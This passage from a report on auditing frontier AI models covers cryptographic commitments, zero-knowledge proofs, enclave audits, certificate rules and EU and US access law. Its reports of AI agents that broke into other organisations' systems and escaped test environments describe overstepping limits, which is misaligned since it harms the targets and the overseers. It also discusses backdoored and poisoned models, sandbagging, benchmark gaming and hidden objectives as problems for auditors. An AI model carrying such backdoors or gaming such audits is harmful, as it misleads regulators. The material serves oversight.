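A commitment fixes secret data without revealing it. The developer hashes the weights together with a long random number and publishes the hash. Other weights would not match it, so the developer can't switch them later. Without the random number, outsiders could hash every public model and see whether the developer was secretly using one of them.

If the auditor chooses the test prompts after the developer has committed to a set of weights, the developer can't train the model on those prompts first. A developer could still commit to ten models, test them all and publicise only the best score, so the auditor should insist on a permanent public log of every commitment and result.

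A commitment alone doesn't show that the test used the committed weights. The developer could show this by revealing the weights, but few commercial developers would.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use such proofs to support a claimed score:

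1. The developer converts the model into a set of equations and generates two keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.
2. The developer runs the model on a public test set.
3. For each test input, the developer produces a proof that weights with a particular hash gave the stated output.
4. The developer bundles these proofs, or produces one further proof that they are all valid and yield the stated score.

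This shows that a model with that score exists. To check that it is the model in use, a customer can later pick any answer they received and challenge the provider to prove that weights with the same hash produced it. The provider can answer users immediately and generate proofs afterwards, and if challenges are random, it needs to prove only some of its answers. Each proof covers only the challenged answer, so the assurance about the others is statistical.

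*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) also covers training. The developer commits to the training data and proves that training on it produced the committed weights. An auditor can then request any agreed calculation on the data or weights, with proof that the result is correct. A check for copyrighted pictures in a set of 1,020 training images cost $108. The models were small image classifiers and recommenders, and the method reveals their architecture.

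Most systems for large models check the arithmetic with a protocol called sumcheck, because each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. For example, the formula f(a, b) = 1 + 2a + b gives the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 when a and b are each 0 or 1. The developer claims that these numbers add up to 10.

- The developer adds up the formula over b and sends g(a) = 3 + 4a. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 7 = 10.
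- The verifier picks a random value, say a = 5, for which g is 23. The developer sends f(5, b) = 11 + b, and the verifier checks that 11 + 12 = 23.
- The verifier picks b = 7, which gives 18. The developer uses the commitment to prove that f(5, 7) really is 18.

A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false g, such as 3 + 5a. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random value of a almost always exposes the difference by the last step. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of terms, and a sum of a million terms needs only about 20. For functions such as softmax, the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table. Random masking can keep the messages from revealing the weights.

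### What these proofs cost

South and colleagues' largest language model had 250,000 parameters, and proving one token took 46 minutes. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. By November, Solberg could prove a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor (*Sable*, 2026). The table adds figures from Xia and colleagues and from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of links between AI agents and blockchains.

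| System | Model and parameters | Seconds per token | What one proof covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl | nanoGPT, 0.25 million | 2,781 | One token | South and colleagues |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 0.34–0.47 | Whole sequence | Xia and colleagues |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | 150 | One token | *Toward Web 4.0* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 0.39 | One pass over 2,048 tokens | Xia and colleagues |
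| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 0.019 | Not stated; vendor's own figure | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.023 | Whole sequence of 4,096 tokens | Solberg |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | 0.009 | By default, one new token per 1,024-token window | Solberg |

Xia and colleagues warn that such figures aren't directly comparable, since hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, looks fastest partly because its model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Its default proof also certifies just one token per window, so it takes about nine seconds per certified token. Solberg, who describes FlashProve, is a competitor.

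Comparisons within one system are a better guide to the effect of size. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104, 222 and 526 seconds for the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2, on ordinary processors and with 16 tokens of input. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves most of the operations behind a model's score on inputs that an auditor picks. Its proving time for 512 tokens rose only from 16 seconds at 0.125 billion parameters to 131 seconds at 13 billion, but committing to the weights took 124–142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, committing to the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take about two and a half hours, once for each version.

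Solberg puts the price of one 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. An audit with 10,000 such prompts would cost about $640, which is affordable for a certificate, and take a single processor eleven days. But unlike FlashProve, Sable does not hide the model's weights. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

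Both systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one most providers run. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change with the software and the other requests the chip is processing. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses exact integer arithmetic. The two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. The proof covers only the integer version, so the auditor has to test that version and the provider has to serve it.

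*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster scheme, in which the provider commits to every intermediate value of a run and then reveals a small part of them for checking. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the customer sees the weights in the revealed part and gets no direct evidence about the rest of the run.

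### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A chip inside it can sign a statement about which software is running. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use an enclave to run an auditor's private tests on a developer's private weights without revealing either to the other party.

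1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software together with the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. They then send in the weights and the tests, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and test data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
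5. To serve users, another enclave loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. It signs each answer together with the audit result.

The last step solves the problem of the swapped model for every answer, where a system of challenges would cover only a few.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, rounded to 4 bits per weight, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the cost as 21.7 times that of graphics-processor inference, but they list prices per 100,000 tokens of $5.80 for the enclave and $0.12 for the graphics processor, a factor of 48. The 21.7 figure matches their numbers for an ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect an overhead of about five times once enclaves can use graphics processors.

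Model size is a harder limit. At the time of the paper, an enclave could use only one graphics processor at a time. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, more than an 80-gigabyte chip can hold, so the audit would need a quantised version. A year later, Seth and Sankarapu still considered models above 405 billion parameters out of practical reach.

Everyone involved also has to trust the manufacturer, because whoever controls its signing key could sign a false result. Researchers have broken several enclave designs by observing side effects of the computation or tampering with memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several vendors, so that users can rely on whichever vendor they trust. Using several vendors makes the result harder to fake, but an attacker then needs to break only one enclave to obtain the weights.

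*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* applies the same design to individual decisions, so that a rejected applicant can check which model scored their proposal. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full cryptographic proofs for on-demand audits where the parties want to trust only cryptography, checks on a sample of computations for high-traffic services, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. That division still seems right, although full proofs will probably become practical in more cases as they require less computation.

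### A proven score on a poor test

All these methods establish which computation ran, but that is evidence of safety only if the computation tested for the relevant failures. A supplier could commit to the backdoored robot's weights and give a valid cryptographic proof that it stopped correctly in 10,000 drives on a floor without stickers. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that proofs of training have the same weakness, because correctly executed training on poisoned data also yields a valid proof.

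A claim backed by a proof or an enclave can still be what Seth and Sankarapu call fragile, meaning that outsiders can check the result but the evidence may not support the conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about verifying and auditing before the science can support it, since there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the existing benchmarks, and signing a benchmark score does not remove that doubt. Proofs and enclaves are most useful for a bounded claim that already has a good test, such as a refusal rate on a defined set of requests.

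### Which changes end a certificate

A certificate that expires only when the hash of the weights changes would miss other changes that affect safety. An adapter sits in a separate file, so loading one leaves the base model's hash unchanged, even if the adapter contains a backdoor like those Lelle planted. A new system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before every conversation, doesn't alter the weights either, but in peralice's small experiment, one added line made a model cheat far less often. Giving a model new tools also leaves the hash unchanged, but a mistake that would be harmless in text could then delete a database.

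The evidence on tools and settings is mostly expert opinion. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much about other settings from a test in one. Anka Reuel of Stanford adds that expanding an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several agents, introduces more sources of variation. A certificate about a system's behaviour should therefore contain a hash of a list of everything that shapes that behaviour, including the weights, adapters, system prompt, tool definitions and numerical software.

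Some results can still hold after the weights change. Suppose a certified model fails on at most 0.1% of requests, and a new version gives a different answer on at most 0.1% of the same kind of request. The new version can fail on at most 0.2%, because it can only add failures where the answers differ. This works well for a classifier with a few possible outputs, but it is much less useful for a language model, because a quantised version will rarely write a long answer in exactly the same words.

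Schnabl and colleagues propose another way to handle quantisation, in which an enclave quantises the model and signs the hashes of both versions. A developer can then prove that the audited version came from the deployed one. They suggest that this makes the audit a valid approximation for the full model, but the signature proves only the audited version's origin, not that the two behave alike. In their tests, the two versions gave toxic answers to 2.4% and 2.6% of 500 prompts. That is 12 and 13 answers, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

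There is no comparable shortcut for fine-tuning. A few hundred steps can undo refusal training, and proving that a safeguard survives every small change to the parameters is even harder than proving an ordinary rule. A developer can, however, prove how it fine-tuned the model. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 122–249 seconds per training step for adapters on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, so a thousand steps would take about one and a half to three days. The auditor would then know exactly which data was used, but would still have to test the resulting model.

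A reasonable set of rules based on this evidence would be:

| Change | Weight hash | What can carry over | What needs a new audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same files and software on an identical server | Same | Everything | Nothing |
| Different chip or numerical software | Same | Constraints on the weights | Proofs that assume the old arithmetic, and a sample of the tests |
| Quantisation | New | The record of origin, and a failure rate if answers rarely differ | Proofs, probes and other test results |
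| Fine-tuning | New | Proofs that don't depend on the changed weights | Everything else |
| New or altered adapter | Same for the base model | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning |
| New system prompt | Same | Weight constraints, and rules proven for every input | Behavioural tests and activation results |
| New tools or permissions | Same | Weight constraints, and rules proven for every input | Tests of the whole system, including what the tools allow it to do |

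The fourth row is useful because it lets a developer retrain part of a model without losing the guarantee. In Francobaldi and Lombardi's networks, for example, the proof depends only on the limits and the last layer, so the developer can retrain the large network in front of them. An ordinary language model isn't divided into a part that the proof depends on and a part that can be retrained freely.

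### Tests that anyone can replay

Outsiders can use hashes and signatures to check a record, but someone still has to make the record complete. Tang argues that when a laboratory publishes a safety report today, outsiders cannot confirm that it describes the system they are using or that the test transcript is complete. Operating system makers have handled a similar problem with reproducible builds, in which every component has a hash and anyone with the same list of hashes has the same software.

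Tang, who worked on Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, proposes that each deployed version carry a hash in its name and that the provider run it deterministically, so the same input always gives the same output. An enclave would record the complete tests behind the safety report. The developer would also place an identical copy of the model in escrow and commit in advance to the conditions for releasing it, such as when public models have overtaken it on every risk the developer tracks. Once the model is released, anyone could rerun the tests and compare the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could confirm individual outputs.

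Public replay is a stronger check than a signature, because people who trust neither the laboratory nor the chip maker can repeat the work and try prompts the auditor never thought of. But the model may not become public until years after the decision to deploy it, so the main benefit is that a laboratory knows outsiders will eventually catch a false report.

Publishing the tests conflicts with the design by Schnabl and colleagues, which keeps the test data hidden so that developers can't train on them. An auditor can resolve this conflict by committing to the tests at the time of the audit and publishing them along with the model. Developers can then train on those tests, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model.

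## What the law asks for and what access auditors get

An auditor can hash a model's weights or train a probe on its activations only if the developer grants access or the law requires it. The European Commission gained the power to demand a developer's weights in August 2026. American laws rely much more on what developers disclose about themselves.

### What the EU requires from developers

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The evaluation duty doesn't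 mention weights or activations, so a provider could comply with behavioural tests alone if those are the state of the art.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those who don't follow it have to show what the EU AI Act's *Article 55* calls "alternative adequate means".

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific about access. Evaluation teams should receive, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, written reasoning and logits, which are its raw scores for each possible next token. They should also get the version with the fewest safety mitigations, relevant training data and enough time, typically at least 20 business days. This is enough access to train a probe or search for harmful prompts with gradients. The list doesn't include the weights, which an auditor would need to compare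 a model with its parent. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the developer decide first what to provide.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists the Code's examples of evaluation methods, which include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. All of them involve running a model and judging what it does. The Code comes closest to proof in its examples of safety mitigations, which include techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about behaviour, but it doesn't require developers to use these techniques.

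Developers who sign the Code must also bring in independent external evaluators before release, with two exceptions. The first applies if a developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The Code compares the two models by their benchmark scores and known characteristics, rather than by their weights as in the comparisons described earlier. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, or only negligibly higher, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A fine-tuned model with an unnoticed backdoor could meet both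 conditions. The Code could sensibly require a weight comparison too whenever a developer uses this exception for a fine-tuned version of its own model, because the developer already has both sets of weights.

After release, external evaluators should get free access to the most capable version of a model and to the one with the fewest mitigations. The developer's disclosure rules can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

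Elsewhere, the Code's rules on weights are mostly about protecting them. Developers have to keep a register of every stored copy, encrypt the weights and limit how many people can access them. The Code's rule on background checks also applies to access by external evaluators. These precautions are reasonable, but they give a developer grounds to refuse an auditor who asks for more access.

### The Commission's power to demand weights

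The Commission can go further than the Code. It can first ask a provider for documentation and other information under Article 91, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). If the information is insufficient, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to demand access through an API, which lets software send inputs and receive outputs, or by other technical means, "including source code", but doesn't mention weights.

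The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removed this uncertainty in July. The access that the Commission requests must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and it may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

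The third item seems to cover activation patching and ablation. The fourth could cover fine-tuning, since developers' own staff routinely fine-tune models. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test and train the model to pass it.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must commit to confidentiality and adequate security, and the provider can object to an appointment. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law.

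WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

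In October, the AI Office began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report of the investigation and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts this exemption but argues that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may challenge this interpretation in court.

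The outcome matters for audits of weights because a model can do harm inside a laboratory months before anyone sells it. If the exemption covers such incidents, the Commission might have to wait for the model's release before demanding access.

So far, the reported steps are requests for information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission has neither found an infringement nor imposed a penalty on the two companies. The power to demand weights exists in law, but there is no public example of how it would work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also describes a whistleblower tool that lets employees report violations securely. Their reports could provide evidence that examining the weights would not, such as a test result that a company chose not to report.

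### American laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outside evaluators were involved. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

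SB 53 mentions weights only as something to protect. A developer must explain in its framework how it secures unreleased weights against theft and tampering, but the law gives independent auditors no right to examine the weights. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. Seth and Sankarapu incorrectly write that it has no such penalties, unlike SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. They are right that SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit before release.

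SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. How closely auditors examine the model itself will depend on what they have to check. Records and interviews may be enough for an auditor to establish whether a company followed its own framework, but the auditor can learn little from them about whether the company's model has a backdoor.

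Two California bills concern AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm caused by its model. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. An approved or registered auditor would still need access to a model's weights to check a claim about them.

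At the federal level, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it.

### The audit gap and the 21 instruments

Seth and Sankarapu define the audit gap as the distance between the level of access needed to produce the evidence a law accepts and the level independent verifiers can get in practice. They rank access in five levels: behavioural, outside-the-box, grey-box, white-box and state-embedded, where government bodies use their legal powers to check the model. If the law's evidence requires grey-box access and auditors can only query the model, the gap is two levels wide.

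They apply this to an inventory of 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, codes and guidelines from 13 jurisdictions, and four are included for comparison, such as the vetoed SB 1047 and the developers' own safety frameworks. Each instrument gets a colour:

| Colour | Meaning | Number of instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Green and Amber | Verifiers can check some claims routinely and others only in part | 1 |
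| Amber | Verifiers could close the gap with better access arrangements | 16 |
| Red | The necessary access is not in use at scale | 3 |
| Not coded | A non-binding United Nations resolution | 1 |

The only partly Green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, which combines software tests with a questionnaire. It does well because behavioural tests can support most of its claims, such as robustness to specified inputs.

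The colours depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text. They code Article 55 and SB 53 as presuming the same access (behavioural plus documentation), which by their own definition should give equal gaps, yet they colour Article 55 Amber and SB 53 Red. They do so because they think SB 53 implies claims about catastrophic risk that such evidence can't support. But the EU's Code also requires developers to show that the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable, which seems just as hard to verify. Their sensitivity analysis also refers to four Red entries, while their table contains three.

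The five-step scale is also a problem because it ranks outside-the-box access below white-box access. This makes it look as if an auditor with the weights must also have the training records, but Casper and colleagues treat the two kinds of access as separate.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, and they tested whether their conclusion holds under different choices for the most debatable entries. The inventory is good evidence that most governments accept behavioural tests and documents, even for claims that these can't settle, though it would be misleading to read it as a measurement.

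The inventory also predates the Commission's July regulation. The Commission and its experts can now demand white-box access, which largely closes the legal part of the gap for them. Even with that access, they would still lack a reliable method for checking a claim such as "this model has no hidden objective".

### What evaluators receive in practice

Most outside evaluators work under voluntary agreements. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 frontier models, mainly through behavioural access, with grey-box access to some. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has behavioural access under confidentiality agreements. Apollo Research also receives documentation.

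The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares what developers gave outside testers in late 2025. A "helpful-only" model is a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Developer | Highest access reported | Longest continuous period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | API access, including to early versions | Not reported |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | 2–3 weeks |
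| Google DeepMind | API access without safety filters | 3–5 weeks |
| xAI | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | More than 5 weeks |
| Z.ai | Helpful-only or base model, without filters | Not reported |

The indicator found no mention of external testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined. Anyone can download the weights of some of these models, including DeepSeek's R1, so the lack of a formal agreement doesn't always prevent a white-box audit. None of the developers reported giving testers the weights of a closed model. OpenAI's longest period was also shorter than the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, although the Commission could not yet enforce the rules then.

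An evaluator's independence depends on who controls the reporting as well as on access to the model, because a developer that decides what is reported can leave out an awkward finding without falsifying anything. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI had the final say on which findings appeared in its system cards, although evaluators could publish independently about the released model. At Google DeepMind, internal experts reviewed the outside testers' results, rated their severity and wrote the reports.

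The Commission's talks over Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, show the weakness of voluntary access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that by May 2026, Commission officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access. OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model without being asked. The only public body that had tested Mythos directly was UK AISI, which has no power to regulate AI companies. The Commission is now in a stronger bargaining position because it can fine a provider that refuses access.

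In September, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Apollo's four-month project inside OpenAI is an early example. Working inside the company should help evaluators most with questions about training and internal use, which require records and conversations with staff. It doesn't automatically give them the weights, and the developer can still decide whom to invite.

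### Grades of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different access, so readers need to know roughly how hard it would have been to mislead the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's findings, including a finding that the model is unsafe.

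Such levels would make certificates easier to compare, and a regulator could demand a higher one for more dangerous models. But a single level for the whole model could hide important differences. An auditor might have excellent evidence that the deployed weights match the tested ones and almost none about whether the model has hidden objectives. It would be better to grade each claim separately.

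### What aviation does differently

Aviation regulators can require stronger evidence partly because they first limit what a system has to do. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works with people. Applicants define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system must work, and show that their training and test data cover it. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE, takes a similar approach to models that stop learning before they enter service.

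Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in camera images. Engineers might divide its operating domain into ten bands of distance, four kinds of light and three levels of rain, which gives 120 combinations. They can check that each combination has enough test images, and a monitor can alert the pilot when conditions fall outside all of them. If the network is small enough, they may also be able to prove that it follows a rule across part of the domain.

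Nobody can list the combinations for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users can type anything and may be trying to make it fail. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that aviation and medical regulators can rely on testing partly because engineers understand how devices fail, and because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which the devices operate.

Several parts of the approach still apply to language models. A certificate can state the uses it covers, apply only to fixed weights, and require more evidence where a failure would do more harm. A narrow deployment can also have something close to an operating domain. If a model only sorts aircraft maintenance reports into twelve categories, its possible outputs are known, and past reports provide realistic tests. The same weights would need a separate assessment if they were used in a public chatbot.

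### The case for and against mandatory white-box evidence

Supporters of a mandate argue that self-attestation relies too heavily on companies that have a commercial interest in releasing their models. A developer that chooses the tests, runs them and writes the report can overlook a problem even if everyone involved is honest. Voluntary outside testing helps, but the developer can limit access or refuse it. A legal right to access the weights would let auditors choose their own methods, including ones the developer had not prepared for.

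The most practical objection to giving auditors access to a model's weights is that the weights could be stolen. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and a thief could remove the model's refusals with a little further training. Each additional person with access increases the risk. Auditors with de facto white-box access work on the developer's premises or in an enclave and never take a copy away. This reduces the risk, but an auditor's account can still be hacked.

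Developers also worry about trade secrets, because white-box access can reveal a model's architecture and other valuable design choices. The Commission's regulation deals with this through confidentiality duties and checks on experts' independence. These safeguards seem adequate for a small number of government evaluations, but they would be harder to enforce if hundreds of private auditors had similar access.

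A better reason for caution is that the methods are immature, which is why Seth and Sankarapu made their pilot voluntary. A law that required a minimum probe score would encourage developers to train models to pass, whether or not the probe detected deception. Seth and Sankarapu also want legal texts to state more clearly what behavioural evidence can and can't establish.

There are also too few qualified people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by the think tank Pour Demain that the AI Office's staffing looks inadequate. The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to audit frontier models have recently worked with the companies that make them. Seth and Sankarapu add that the main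 evaluators are mostly based in the United States and Britain, so other countries that used them would depend on a few foreign organisations.

These objections are stronger against requiring a particular kind of internal evidence than against giving regulators access. A regulator with access can use a new method as soon as it works, while a law that prescribes today's probes could be outdated within a year. The EU's current arrangement therefore seems about right, since it lets the Commission demand weights but doesn't make developers pass a fixed internal test. That access will be of little use if the AI Office can't hire people to examine the weights.

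### What a regulator could require now

Regulators don't have to wait for better interpretability methods to ask for better evidence. They could match their requirements to the claim a developer makes:

| Claim | What a regulator could require | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| These are the tested weights | Hashes of all deployed files and a signed record of updates | The files, or an enclave that checks them |
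| The weights satisfy a constraint | An independent check, and an explanation of what the constraint guarantees | Weights |
| A small network obeys an exact rule | A proof from a sound verifier that states the input region and arithmetic | Weights |
| A language model rarely fails at a defined task | An upper bound on the failure rate, using tests that the auditor chose | Black-box |
| A model lacks a dangerous capability | Tests of a helpful-only version, and fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability | Fine-tuning |
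| A safeguard resists tampering | The amount of training needed to undo it with several named methods | Weights or fine-tuning |
| A model has no backdoor | A comparison with a trusted parent if one exists, training records and a list of searches | Weights and training data |
| A model has no hidden objective | A report of the searches and their known error rates, with no certificate of absence | White-box and training records |

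The EU's Code already comes close to the requirement for dangerous capabilities. It calls for evaluators to guard against sandbagging and lists fine-tuning as one method. Regulators could introduce several of the other requirements through the standardised protocols that Article 55 mentions, without changing the Act.

A regulator could ask auditors to test their methods for finding hidden objectives on models with planted objectives and on harmless ones. Suppose the auditors find eight of ten planted objectives, wrongly flag one of ten harmless models, and then find nothing in the developer's model. That result would be some evidence against a hidden objective, although real objectives might be harder to find than planted ones. The developer could report that the search found nothing and publish those error rates, and the regulator could forbid the developer from advertising the result as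 proof that the model has no hidden objective.
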